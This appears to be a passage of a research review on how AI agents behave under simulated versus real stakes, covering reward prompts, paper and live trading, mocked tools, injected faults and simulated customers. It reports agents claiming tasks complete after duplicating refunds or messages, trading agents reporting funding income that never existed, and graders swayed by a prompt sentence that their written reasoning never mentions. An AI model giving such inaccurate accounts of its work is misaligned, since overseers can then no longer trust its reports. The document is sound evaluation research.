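Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested in *Artificial Effort* whether models perform better when promised money. They gave 23 models eight tasks from economics experiments, including addition, sudoku and counting zeros in a grid. In one prompt they promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and in another they said there would be no compensation. Accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% without it, a difference well within chance. Telling the models that they were human participants didn't help either. Every model could add three numbers, but they solved only about a quarter of the sudokus, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

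Belotti and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a model has no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed computation. A model can write a longer answer or reason for longer, though their limit of 2,048 tokens restricted both.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found larger effects in five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Before each of more than 1,300 varied tasks, they added a sentence that promised a $1,000 reward, threatened a loss or punishment, or discouraged effort. When offered two tasks, the models more often chose one that came with a reward or a threat of punishment. The encouraging sentences had mixed effects on how the models then did the tasks. Threatening a loss of money raised performance and apparent effort more than promising a reward did in every model except Llama. It also made answers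 longer.

These results are compatible with Belotti's, because another language model graded the answers in Nahum's experiment partly for effort, creativity and attention to detail. A longer answer can score better on those criteria without being more correct. A promised tip is therefore unlikely to help a shop agent add up its invoices correctly, but it might affect which job the agent does first or how much it writes.

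Telling a model what earns praise may affect its behavior more than telling it how much an answer pays, because it changes the objective. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic problems with praise offered either for admitting uncertainty or for confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of answers when uncertainty was praised and 4% when confidence was. Accuracy was identical at medium reasoning effort. At high effort it was 79% against 67%, a difference of only three answers with 24 runs in each condition.

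### When nothing depends on the answer

A clean test of the word "hypothetical" would change only that word, but most comparisons change more. Mikaelson and colleagues also replaced abstract bets with realistic stories. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini became strongly risk-averse in a story about a teachers' pension fund, but that story also introduced a legal duty to the teachers and a ten-year investment, so the models' caution doesn't necessarily mean that they treated the money as real.

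Their token experiment changed less between conditions. Models first chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none, with no stated use for the tokens. The researchers then offered the same choice with a short explanation of what the tokens would determine, such as extra computing power for the model or $10 per token for a human user. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not shift, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts in other models were toward the guaranteed amount.

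Even before the tokens had any assigned value, Kimi K3 treated the bet as worth 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a person. A sandbox prompt that refers to "your balance" may therefore produce bolder behavior than one that refers to the owner's savings, even if the accounts are identical.

*Context Over Content* (2026) isolates the effect of stated consequences in a different task, grading. Language models graded the same 1,520 responses while the researchers varied one sentence in the prompt about the consequences of the verdict. The models were more lenient when the prompt mentioned consequences, but they did not mention that sentence in their written reasoning. A developer who reads only an agent's reasoning could miss this kind of effect.

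Nahum and colleagues tested nearly the opposite message. One of their prefixes was a warning that the task was probably too hard and that effort "will make no real difference". Models avoided tasks with this prefix when they had a choice, and otherwise gave shorter, worse answers. However, the prefix also included a statement that there was no point in trying hard, which a model could reasonably read as an instruction. The experiment can't show whether the models were following that instruction or believed that nobody would use the work.

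### Choosing the size of fake money

The amount and unit of simulated money may affect an agent's behavior, so a developer should report results at several scales. Suppose a simulated shop starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. The developer can multiply every amount by 100, including wholesale prices and what customers are willing to pay, and run the test again. The best strategy is unchanged, so if the agent now orders half as much stock, it is reacting to the size of the numbers. Raising only the starting balance would not isolate this effect, because it also changes what the agent can afford.

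One of the scales tested should match the sums the agent will handle in deployment. Evaluators should also report each model's results separately, because Grok's and Qwen's would partly cancel out in an average. Testing several scales is cheap for short games. Han and colleagues spent less than $160 on their whole study, including failed runs. Simulating a year in a shop costs more, but even two scales would reveal a reversal in the ranking.

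### Spending from a balance that lasts

Most of these experiments ask for isolated choices. A model that turns down a certain $8.5 million in favor of a gamble doesn't have to cover later expenses with whatever it wins. In Han and colleagues' experiment, players accumulate penalties over ten rounds, but a high total never removes an option.

The difference between a single bet and a series of bets from one balance matters most for models that calculate average payoffs. Suppose a bet has an equal chance of increasing the amount staked by 60% or cutting it by half. The average result is a 5% gain, so an agent that maximizes expected value stakes its whole balance each time. But one win and one loss turn $500 into $400, and ten of each leave about $54. Under the Kelly rule, the agent would stake only a sixth of its balance each time. A model's answer to a single bet doesn't show whether it would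 reduce its stakes as its money ran out.

Agents with a lasting balance also learn from their own results. Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with lists of past payoffs, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of nothing. All the leading models moved away from maximizing the average payoff and toward the choices humans make. The shift was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. However, the models only read about these payoffs, which did not come from their own decisions.

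Sreedhar and colleagues also ran a five-round version of their game in which agents carried their money forward, which is closer to how a real account works. Contributions in the "Teamwork Game" fell from 75% in the first round to 55% in the last, while those in the "Taxation Game" rose from 30% to 45%. The effect of the name faded over the rounds, so a one-round test would have overstated it. Even in this version, no agent could run out of money, because each got back at least 40% of whatever it contributed.

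## Paper trading and live trading by AI agents

Financial markets are useful for measuring how much a missing friction matters, because a test can use real prices without real money. In paper trading, an agent places orders at actual market prices, but a program simulates the fills and tracks an imaginary balance. The agent sees the same news and price movements as any other trader, and the simulation replaces only the steps between placing an order and owning the asset.

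Tests described as live can still be paper trading. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 days but simulated every trade. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, sent their agents' orders to a practice account at a real broker. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) used real orders for 18% of its agents' positions and simulated the rest.

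### From decision to fill

Suppose an agent wants to buy 100 prediction-market contracts that it thinks are worth 55 cents each. The highest price any buyer offers, the bid, is 49 cents. The lowest price any seller will accept, the ask, is 51 cents. A simple paper-trading program fills the order at the midpoint, 50 cents, so the agent gets 100 contracts for $50.

In a real market, the price may change before an order arrives. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents trade on the exchange Kalshi, using prices collected at the start of each decision cycle. An agent could then search the web and think before trading, so it might act on slightly old prices. A simulator that fills the order at the price the agent saw ignores any price change during this delay.

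The agent also has to buy at the ask, not the midpoint. Zhang and colleagues write that the spread, the gap between bid and ask, is often 2 to 5 cents in prediction markets. A trader who buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 has immediately lost 4% of the stake, so Zhang and colleagues valued every open position at the bid. In *LiveTradeBench*, by contrast, a trade leaves the portfolio's value unchanged, so an agent can replace all its holdings every day for free. Yu and colleagues defend this by saying they chose heavily traded assets, whose prices a small order would barely move. That is a fair reason to leave out the order's effect on the price, but a trader still pays the spread and the fee on a small order.

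Someone also has to take the other side of the trade. If sellers offer only 30 contracts at 51 cents and the next 70 at 53, the full order costs $52.40. That is an average of 2.4 cents per contract more than the agent expected, a difference called slippage, and it cuts the agent's expected profit from $5 to $2.60. If the agent refuses to pay more than 51 cents, it gets 30 contracts, or none if another buyer takes them first.

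The orders that go unfilled in live trading may be the better ones, because other traders also want underpriced contracts. Suppose an agent places ten orders, of which five would earn $10 each and five would lose $8 each. A paper account fills all ten and gains $10. If the real market fills all five losing orders but only three of the winning ones, a live account loses $10.

The exchange's fee comes next, and it is usually the easiest friction to simulate because exchanges publish it. The last step is market impact, the effect of the order on the price. After the agent buys the 51-cent contracts, the next buyer faces an offer of 53 cents. A paper order doesn't move the price because it never reaches the market.

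One small account buying a popular stock has a negligible effect on its price, but many copies of one model may place the same order. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which 1,544 of 3,454 active agents, all running on one model, bought the same token within an hour. Each purchase raised the trading volume and price momentum that later agents saw. A paper-trading test of a single agent would not show this effect.

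### How small costs add up

A simple formula covers most of these costs:

net return = gross return − turnover × (fees + half the spread + impact)

Turnover is the total value of all purchases and sales divided by the account balance. The three costs are percentages of the value traded. Each trade costs half the spread because the cost is measured from the midpoint between the bid and ask.

An agent that trades its whole balance each time and earns 0.10% before costs on each of 200 round trips (a purchase and a sale) makes 20% without compounding. *The Control Layer* charges simulated positions a fee of 0.09% per round trip, which would total 18% and leave the agent with a 2% profit. Slippage of 0.05% per round trip would cost another 10%, resulting in an 8% loss. A simulator that underestimates slippage by 0.05% per round trip can therefore make a losing strategy look profitable.

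The same error hardly matters for an agent that trades rarely. In one of Qu and Chen's tests, an agent managed $1 million for a year and replaced about 15% of its portfolio every two weeks. Its simulated costs came to $3,353, about 0.34% of the account.

The formula leaves out orders that never fill, which cost nothing directly but change what the agent owns. It also leaves out the cost of holding a position, such as interest on borrowed money.

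### The same decisions at different costs

The formula treats the agent's decisions as fixed. Only a different experiment can show whether the agent would decide differently if it knew about the costs or if the money were real.

Researchers can add trading costs after decisions have been made, which leaves the decisions unchanged. *AEL* (2026) subtracts a cost for each logged portfolio change, proportional to the share of the portfolio traded. A strategy that followed price momentum smoothly still performed fairly well after these costs. Strategies that change their policy abruptly trade more and therefore incur higher costs.

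*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) reports that few researchers have checked whether trading leaderboard rankings hold when execution assumptions change. *TradingMoE* (2026) re-ran a stock-market test with costs from zero to 0.50% per trade. The paper's own system, which traded about 130% of its portfolio's value a day, remained profitable up to a cost of about 0.28%. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped making money at about half that cost. Above 0.30%, every active strategy did worse than holding the NASDAQ index.

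Costs don't always change how agents rank. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), the researchers' own system led the other language-model agents in three settings without costs, and in the same three with a 0.10% charge. It also traded less than two of its main rivals in every test period. A proportional fee takes more from rivals that trade more, so it is unlikely to erase such a lead.

The largest reported gap between returns with ideal and realistic execution is in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026). An agent traded the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ethereum once a week on price data from May 2021 to May 2026. With ideal execution, it returned 96.5%. With commissions, slippage, delays and limits on how much it could buy at once, it returned 13.6%, slightly less than the 14.3% from buying and holding the three assets. The simulator rejected 62 orders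 in the realistic run and none in the ideal one.

The gap corresponds to losing about 0.2% of the portfolio per week for five years. This agent followed fixed rules, so the gap does not measure language models. It also does not show what a real account would have lost, because the realistic result depends on the simulator's assumptions. Risk control affected the outcome too. When Xue kept the realistic execution but removed the limits on position size, the return fell to 7.5% and rejected orders rose to 221.

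The gap between ideal and realistic execution was much smaller on artificial price data, where returns were 48.6% and 42.3% respectively. Higher transaction costs cut the return to 38.3%, but longer delays cut it further, to 27.6%, and left almost 40% of the ordered volume unfilled. A simulator that charges the correct fee but fills every order immediately can therefore leave out most of the loss.

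### Checking a cost model against a broker

Researchers often leave costs out altogether. Qu and Chen cite an audit by Xia and colleagues of 77 studies of language-model trading. Of the 19 main studies in which agents acted on their own results, only one reported an explicit model of transaction costs.

*CLQT* offers four levels of trading costs. The default charges 0.02% for the spread, 0.005% in commission and 0.01% for slippage. It also adds an estimate of market impact that grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large has twice the impact per share. The highest level instead uses the Almgren–Chriss model, which separates an order's lasting effect on the price from its temporary effect.

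Qu and Chen compared their default cost level with fills from a commercial broker. The broker charged about $1 per fill, while their model would charge $10 on a $200,000 trade, so the simulated commission was, if anything, too high. The spread also passed their check. But the fills came from the broker's practice account, where orders are simulated and don't move the market, so the comparison could not test the estimate of market impact, which is the hardest cost to get right.

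Costs at the highest level took about 5.3% of the portfolio every two weeks, and the agent lost about 75% of its money in a year when the stock market rose. Qu and Chen concluded that they had set the level incorrectly. An agent's score under those costs would have been less realistic than its score with no costs.

### Live accounts on Kalshi

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each model made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes and could put at most 15% of its account into one market. Nobody overrode the models' trades. On March 6, four newer models began paper trading at the same live prices.

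| Model | Money | Days | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Real | 57 | 361 | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | Real | 57 | 424 | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Real | 57 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Real | 57 | 886 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Real | 57 | 664 | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Real | 57 | 129 | −30.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Paper | 3 | 5 | +1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Paper | 3 | 46 | −0.1% |
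| GLM-5 | Paper | 3 | 12 | −4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Paper | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Comparing the paper accounts' returns with the real accounts' is nearly meaningless because the two groups contain different models and the real accounts traded for 19 times as long. At the real accounts' average pace, a model would lose about 1.4% in three days. The three paper accounts that traded lost an average of 1.0%, so most of their apparent advantage disappears once the periods are equal. Three days is also too short to judge a trader. The Grok 4.20 account, for example, was up 15.5% on February 6 but finished the experiment down 20%.

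The groups' orders were also filled under different rules. Kalshi frequently rejected the real-money models' orders because nobody would trade at the requested price. The paper accounts needed no counterparty, so their orders always filled. Zhang and colleagues give this as a further reason not to compare the groups. They do not report how many orders failed or what those orders would have earned, so the cost of the rejections can't be calculated from their results.

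Rejected orders may also have affected what the models learned. At each cycle, a model received a summary of its recent wins and losses, but a correct prediction added no profit to that summary if the order was rejected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to give a model feedback on a good decision it could not carry out.

The spread probably contributed to the losses, though the study doesn't separate its effect from that of bad predictions. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, which meant trading at the market's price a second time, whereas a contract held until the event is decided settles without another trade. Models that held more positions to the end tended to earn more per trade, but they may also have been better at choosing what to hold.

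Bad predictions clearly hurt results. Most of the settled positions were bets on the weather, and Grok 4.1 Fast won only 15% of its settled bets, compared with 52% for Grok 4.20. The choice of exchange also affected results. From February 9, the same six models traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets. They lost an average of only 1.1% in a month, though one of them made no trades. Trading with real money therefore does not by itself determine how an agent performs.

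### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, covering two groups of agents between February and August 2026. The first group traded in the real-money tournament in which so many agents bought one token within an hour. Users funded 3,505 accounts with the cryptocurrency ether and set each agent's strategy, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. Over 21 days, the agents traded about $20 million worth of 12 highly speculative tokens.

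Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so a token's price had to rise by almost 5% for an agent to break even. At that rate, the agents paid roughly $460,000 in fees. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account got back about half of the money put in. A simulation without trading fees would have left out one of the main features of this market.

The second fleet traded perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price that never expire. Most of its accounts were paper accounts with $10,000 each, but a few users traded real money. Traders on one side of these bets make regular payments, called funding, to traders on the other side. If a trader has borrowed to make a larger bet, the exchange liquidates the position, meaning it closes it, once losses have used up most of the collateral.

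The paper accounts used live prices, but their orders filled without slippage and they neither paid nor received funding. The program also liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The timing matters because liquidations made up only 3.2% of closed positions but 74% of gross losses. Barton and colleagues expect that liquidations would have come earlier and been larger under the exchange's real rules.

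Fees explain only part of the fleet's losses. The program's fee changed twice during the test, so the researchers recalculated the results at a single rate of 0.055% per trade. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000 at that rate, and it would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Leaving fees out of the results therefore would not have made the agents look profitable.

The agents also did worse than human customers of the same exchange. They made money on 41% of their completed trades over four days, compared with 50% for the humans. The humans paid real trading costs, while most of the agents got perfect fills. But the human sample came from a leaderboard, whose traders may be more successful than average.

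Perfect fills can also exaggerate the value of a safety measure. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatic orders to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding liquidations. When prices fall quickly, a real order to sell at a 2% loss may fill at a considerably worse price, so the benefit in a live account could be smaller.

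This fleet contained both paper and real-money accounts, which might have allowed a direct comparison, but the researchers analyzed them as one population and marked the 5,035 real-money fills. A comparison would still have had problems, because users chose whether to risk their own money and only six of the 19 did. Those six may have given their agents more careful instructions.

### Do agents trade differently when costs or money are real?

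The best evidence that a stated cost changes an agent's reasoning comes from tests before the tournament. When Barton and colleagues put the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning. Moving the sentence to the first paragraph, with the same model, wording and market, raised the figure to 74%.

The agents' choices seem to have been affected as well. In one version of the prompt, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. In a later version, the fee appeared next to the information that these tokens typically moved by 10% to 50% a day, and the share fell below 10%. Another language model identified the reasons from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused each decision. Still, the fee was 2.3% throughout, so its place in the prompt appears to have mattered a great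 deal.

*CLQT* reports nearly the opposite experiment, in which the costs changed. The agent replaced 15% of its portfolio per round at the default cost level, 16% at the medium level and 14% at the highest, even when costs were destroying its account. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a single run at each of the two higher levels. A separate program also proposed portfolios and limited the agent's changes, so turnover did not depend on the model alone. Still, the two studies suggest that charging an agent more won't necessarily make it more careful, and that the description of the cost needs testing too.

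Xue tested a broader kind of information, reports on rejected orders, slippage and violations of risk limits. Five models made 52 weekly decisions, either with or without these reports on their own trading. Exposure in the table is a model's target for the share of the account to commit late in the test. A target above 100% requires borrowing.

| Model | Exposure with reports | Exposure without | Return with reports | Return without |
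|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 97% | −23.2% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 101% | −30.8% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 107% | 102% | −12.5% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 110% | −30.6% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 117% | −16.9% | −26.6% |

Four of the five models aimed to risk less when they received the reports, although two of them lost more money. The reports combined trading costs with risk warnings, so the experiment can't show which part had the effect. GLM-5 reduced its exposure just as much when Xue gave it made-up reports. Each model ran only once in each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

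Agents that mention a danger do not always act more cautiously. When agents in the perpetual-futures fleet opened a position, they calculated how far the price could move before liquidation 45% of the time. Barton and colleagues found that the agents that made this calculation bet the same amount as the others and were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%. A setting chosen by the user largely determined how much the agents borrowed. Agents in this fleet also reported income from funding payments, although the simulator did not include such payments.

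There is far less evidence on trading with real money. None of these studies changes only whether the money is real while keeping the model, instructions and market the same. The closest comparison is with an earlier play-money simulation by the tournament's developers, in which 36,651 agents also rushed into whichever tokens were attracting attention. The similar herding in the real-money tournament suggests that fake stakes are not the only cause. But the simulation's agents created thousands of tokens themselves, while the tournament had a fixed set of 12, so comparing the two can't establish whether real money made herding stronger or weaker.

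A direct test would show the same market to many copies of an agent and randomly tell some that their account was real. Comparing only their first orders would prevent differences in fills from affecting the result. The test would need many repetitions, because models often make different choices in identical situations. Barton and colleagues gave models the same trading scenario three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its bet in 35% of scenarios, and two versions of Qwen 3.7 did so in 90% to 95%. Qwen would probably make different trades in a single paper account and a single live account even if being told the money was real had no effect.

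## Mocked tools and simulated users

A paper-trading program takes its prices and news from a real market and simulates only what happens to the order. Most agent tests have to simulate much more. In a customer-service test, the payment service, the order records and the customer are usually all stand-ins. Developers call a stand-in for a service a mocked tool, and they call a language model that plays the customer a user simulator.

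### Three ways to replace a service

The simplest mocked tool plays back recorded responses. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) runs an agent against its real tools, saves every response, and repeats the run with a fault added. The recordings are realistic because they came from the real service, but they cover only the calls the agent made the first time. If the agent looks up a different order on the second run, there is no saved response. *AgentCheck* sends new calls like this to the real tools, where they can have real consequences.

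A developer can instead write a small working copy of the service with its own database. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve phone apps built this way, including email, a calendar and a shop, with 101 tools between them. If an agent adds a meeting to the calendar, the meeting is there when the agent looks again. But a coded copy never times out or shows an old record unless a programmer adds that behavior. Li and colleagues note in their survey that building such environments by hand is expensive and covers a limited range of situations.

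The third method is to have a language model read the agent's tool call and make up a reply. This takes little work to set up, and the model can answer calls that nobody anticipated. But it may have no reliable record of what has already happened, so its replies can show a refund as issued and later show that no such refund exists.

### A refund that times out

Suppose a shop owes a customer $40, and its agent asks the payment service to send the money. After 30 seconds, the request times out. As *RetryBench* (2026) explains, the request may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished but not yet appeared in the records. Sending it again is correct in the first case but can pay the customer twice in the other two.

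The agent can check the records before it tries again, but they may be out of date. Suppose the service carries out the refund 90 seconds after the request and its search page runs two minutes behind, so the refund becomes visible after 210 seconds. An agent that checks after 40 seconds finds nothing, because the refund hasn't happened yet. Another agent reads about the lag in the documentation, waits two minutes from the timeout and checks after 150 seconds. It also finds nothing, although the refund has already gone through. If both agents resend the request, each customer gets $80.

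Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose that whenever a request is lost, the agent completes the refund within *T* seconds, which means it resends the request by then. If the original request was only slow, and goes through after more than *T* + λ seconds, where λ is the lag in the records, the agent sees the same thing as if the request had been lost. It therefore resends the request, and the customer gets two refunds.

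The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to the request. The service carries out at most one request with each label, so the agent can safely send the same request again with the same label. If the service doesn't accept these keys, the agent can wait until a known time limit has passed, or tell a person that it doesn't know whether the refund went through.

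A mocked tool that always succeeds immediately gives an agent no reason to do any of this. An agent that never checks a payment scores the same as one that does, or higher if the test penalizes extra steps. When Li ran agents without injected faults, they duplicated nothing.

The faults revealed large differences. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and kept a hidden ledger of every action that took effect. The billing service ignored a second refund of the same charge, but repeating an email or ticket created a duplicate. The table shows how often agents duplicated an action after four of the faults.

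| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It succeeded, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress at the timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always checked the records after a timeout, which protected them from duplicating requests as long as the records were current. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 made no duplicates when a check could show whether the request had gone through. But when the request was still in progress, GPT-6 Astra duplicated it in 25% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 68%. The two models would have scored the same in a sandbox that simulated only lost confirmations.

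An unreliable record can lead agents to duplicate more actions than having no record. Frontier models duplicated about 30% of actions when they could look up the result but could not use a key, and only 13% when the service offered no way to look it up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer. Agents rarely noticed their mistakes, and in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, they reported that they had completed the task.

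Idempotency keys reduced duplicates far more than waiting did. Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, and the four models in this experiment attached one in 98% of runs with a fault. For requests still in progress, their duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9%. In another experiment, requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through, and agents created duplicates in 16% of runs even when a program made them wait an hour before checking.

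The real rates may be higher, because Li told the agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that agents could resolve by checking, with most of the increase in the weaker models.

A test that scores only the final balance can reward a lucky retry. If an agent resends a refund without checking whether the first request went through, the balance will still be correct if that request happened to fail. *RetryBench* replays the agent's choice in each hidden situation that fits what the agent saw, so a retry counts as safe only if the evidence supported it.

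### Scores before and after injected faults

Other researchers have added faults to existing benchmarks and measured how much the scores fall. *WAREX* (2025) did this for agents that use websites.

| Benchmark | No faults | Network errors | Server errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

On WebArena, the average run also shrank from 12.6 steps to about three, which suggests that many agents stopped soon after the first error. Improved versions recovered some of the lost success on WebArena, reaching 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors. On a third benchmark, WebVoyager, an improved version raised success under network errors from 2% to 41%, almost the rate without faults. A low score under faults can therefore result from the lack of an easy-to-add retry rule. These agents were weak even without faults, so we can infer little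 about current models from the size of the drop.

The choice of faults matters as much as their number. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) chose faults based on problems that developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents, and used a language model to sort the failures. About 70% of these failures were plain error messages. Delays and calls that never returned made up about 10%, and most of the rest were wrong or unusable answers.

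They then gave 25 tasks to agents running on two open models and injected faults in similar proportions. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished at least 88% of their runs in every setup, so the faults mostly led to worse answers rather than crashes. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no more of its score than the 20-billion-parameter model.

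That drop doesn't reliably predict how agents will perform in deployment. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, so once a fault began, it recurred on every later call it applied to. This probably made some tasks impossible, and the best an agent could do on those was report the broken tool. Iannillo and colleagues call the mixture of faults a stress profile because people are more likely to report bugs that persist. The threads can also be used to estimate how common each fault is relative to the others, but not how often a working service fails.

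In 27 of the 450 runs with this mixture, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from any tool. In 17 of those, it never called a tool, so no fault could affect it. Adding faults can make an agent that guesses look robust unless the scoring penalizes unsupported answers.

A developer also needs to know which faults a retry can fix. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes a soft rate limit, which requires the agent to slow down, from a hard one, which suspends the account. Waiting helps only with the soft limit. On *AgentCheck*, adding a retry raised the weakest agent's success rate after some timeouts from 30% to 100%. But when a tool returned old data, which unlike a timeout gives no sign of an error, the agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever fix Mazumder and Lia tried.

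Delays can also spread when several agents work together. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) added a single one-second delay to ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles write software together. The typical run became about 14 seconds longer, and the average run 48 seconds longer. In a simple two-agent system, the same delay added about one second. Some of the extra time in ChatDev may be ordinary variation, because the agents' conversations can differ from run to run. The experiment measured how long the runs took, not whether they succeeded.

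### When time passes while the agent thinks

Even a sandbox with slow tools may give the agent unlimited time to think. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, customer support and coding pause the environment while the model decides what to do.

In *Gaia2*, simulated time passes while the agent thinks. In one task, the agent must message several colleagues about a cab and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran timed tasks like this one normally and then again without counting thinking time. When thinking time didn't count, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort succeeded in 34.4% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet in 26.7%. When it did count, GPT-5 succeeded in none and Claude in 8.1%. GPT-5 also had the best overall score on *Gaia2*, so a developer who looked only at that score could have chosen it for work with deadlines like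 these.

The reversal is even clearer in faster games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of permitted actions in about half a second. When the games paused while the models responded, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it saw. The snake moved down a row during the 824 milliseconds the model took to answer, and the turn killed it.

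No model averaged more than 17 points in the running games, so speed alone was not enough to score well. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. This raised Jev's average to 24.19, although Jev still played each game without help.

A running clock makes the score depend on how fast the company's servers are. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by advancing the game a fixed amount for each token, or piece of text, that the model generates. This gives a fairer comparison of how efficiently models reason, but a slow model on fast hardware may be the better choice in practice. *GPTNT* (2026), in which two models cooperate to defuse a bomb, offers both a running clock and one that advances by a fixed amount each turn.

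Many deployed agents don't need to respond quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which slow responses were a critical problem for only 14.8% of deployed agents and a marginal one for 59.3%. Many of those agents work in the background, where nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Pausing the clock probably does little harm in a test of an agent that answers email overnight, but it could badly mislead someone choosing an agent for phone calls.

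### Models that invent a tool's reply

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how accurately language models can imitate tools. They gave seven models the current contents of a simulated service, a call to one of its tools and the tool's program code. Each model had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. They then ran the code and compared the results with the models' predictions. The test used 400 calls from 167 environments.

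The models predicted the stored data correctly at least 97% of the time when a call should have left it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when the call should have changed it. Accuracy was 22% to 50% for calls with one or two changes and 8.5% to 17.5% for calls with three to six. The models were often much better at predicting replies than stored data. GLM-5 predicted the exact reply for 81.7% of the calls that changed data, but the correct data for only 21.3%.

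For example, a model simulating a refund tool might reply that it has sent $40 without reducing the shop's balance or adding the refund to the customer's history. An agent that checks the history would find no refund and might send another, while one that trusts the reply would continue without trouble. The simulation therefore penalizes checking records, a habit that would protect a real shop.

One wrong value made the whole prediction wrong, even though some errors would be harmless. For example, a model can't predict a timestamp taken from the clock when the code runs. The models also answered without extended reasoning. On the other hand, they had the program code and a complete copy of the data, but many simulators have to reconstruct the current state from the conversation, and small errors could then build up over a long run.

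Training helped a little. Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters for this task, and it got the data right in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven. It also did badly when a call changed five or more values. A more promising approach may be to let ordinary code keep the records and use a language model only for the text. Li and colleagues list such hybrids as a direction for future research.

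### Simulated and real customers

A simulated customer needs less bookkeeping than a simulated payment service, but it has to behave like a person. The main evidence on simulated customers comes from τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. The customer receives written instructions, such as to return one item and exchange another. The agent must follow company policy, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one.

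Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, and the agent succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one.

The study divides differences in behavior into four kinds: how customers write, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Some of the larger differences were:

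| Behavior | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% of messages | 1.0% for GPT-4o |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% for GPT-4o |
| Order numbers and similar details | 2.6 per message | 4.8 for UserLM-8b |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% for GPT-4o, 3.0% for UserLM-8b |
| Messages trying another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% for GPT-4o |

Zhou and colleagues turned each comparison into a score from 0 to 100:

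score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

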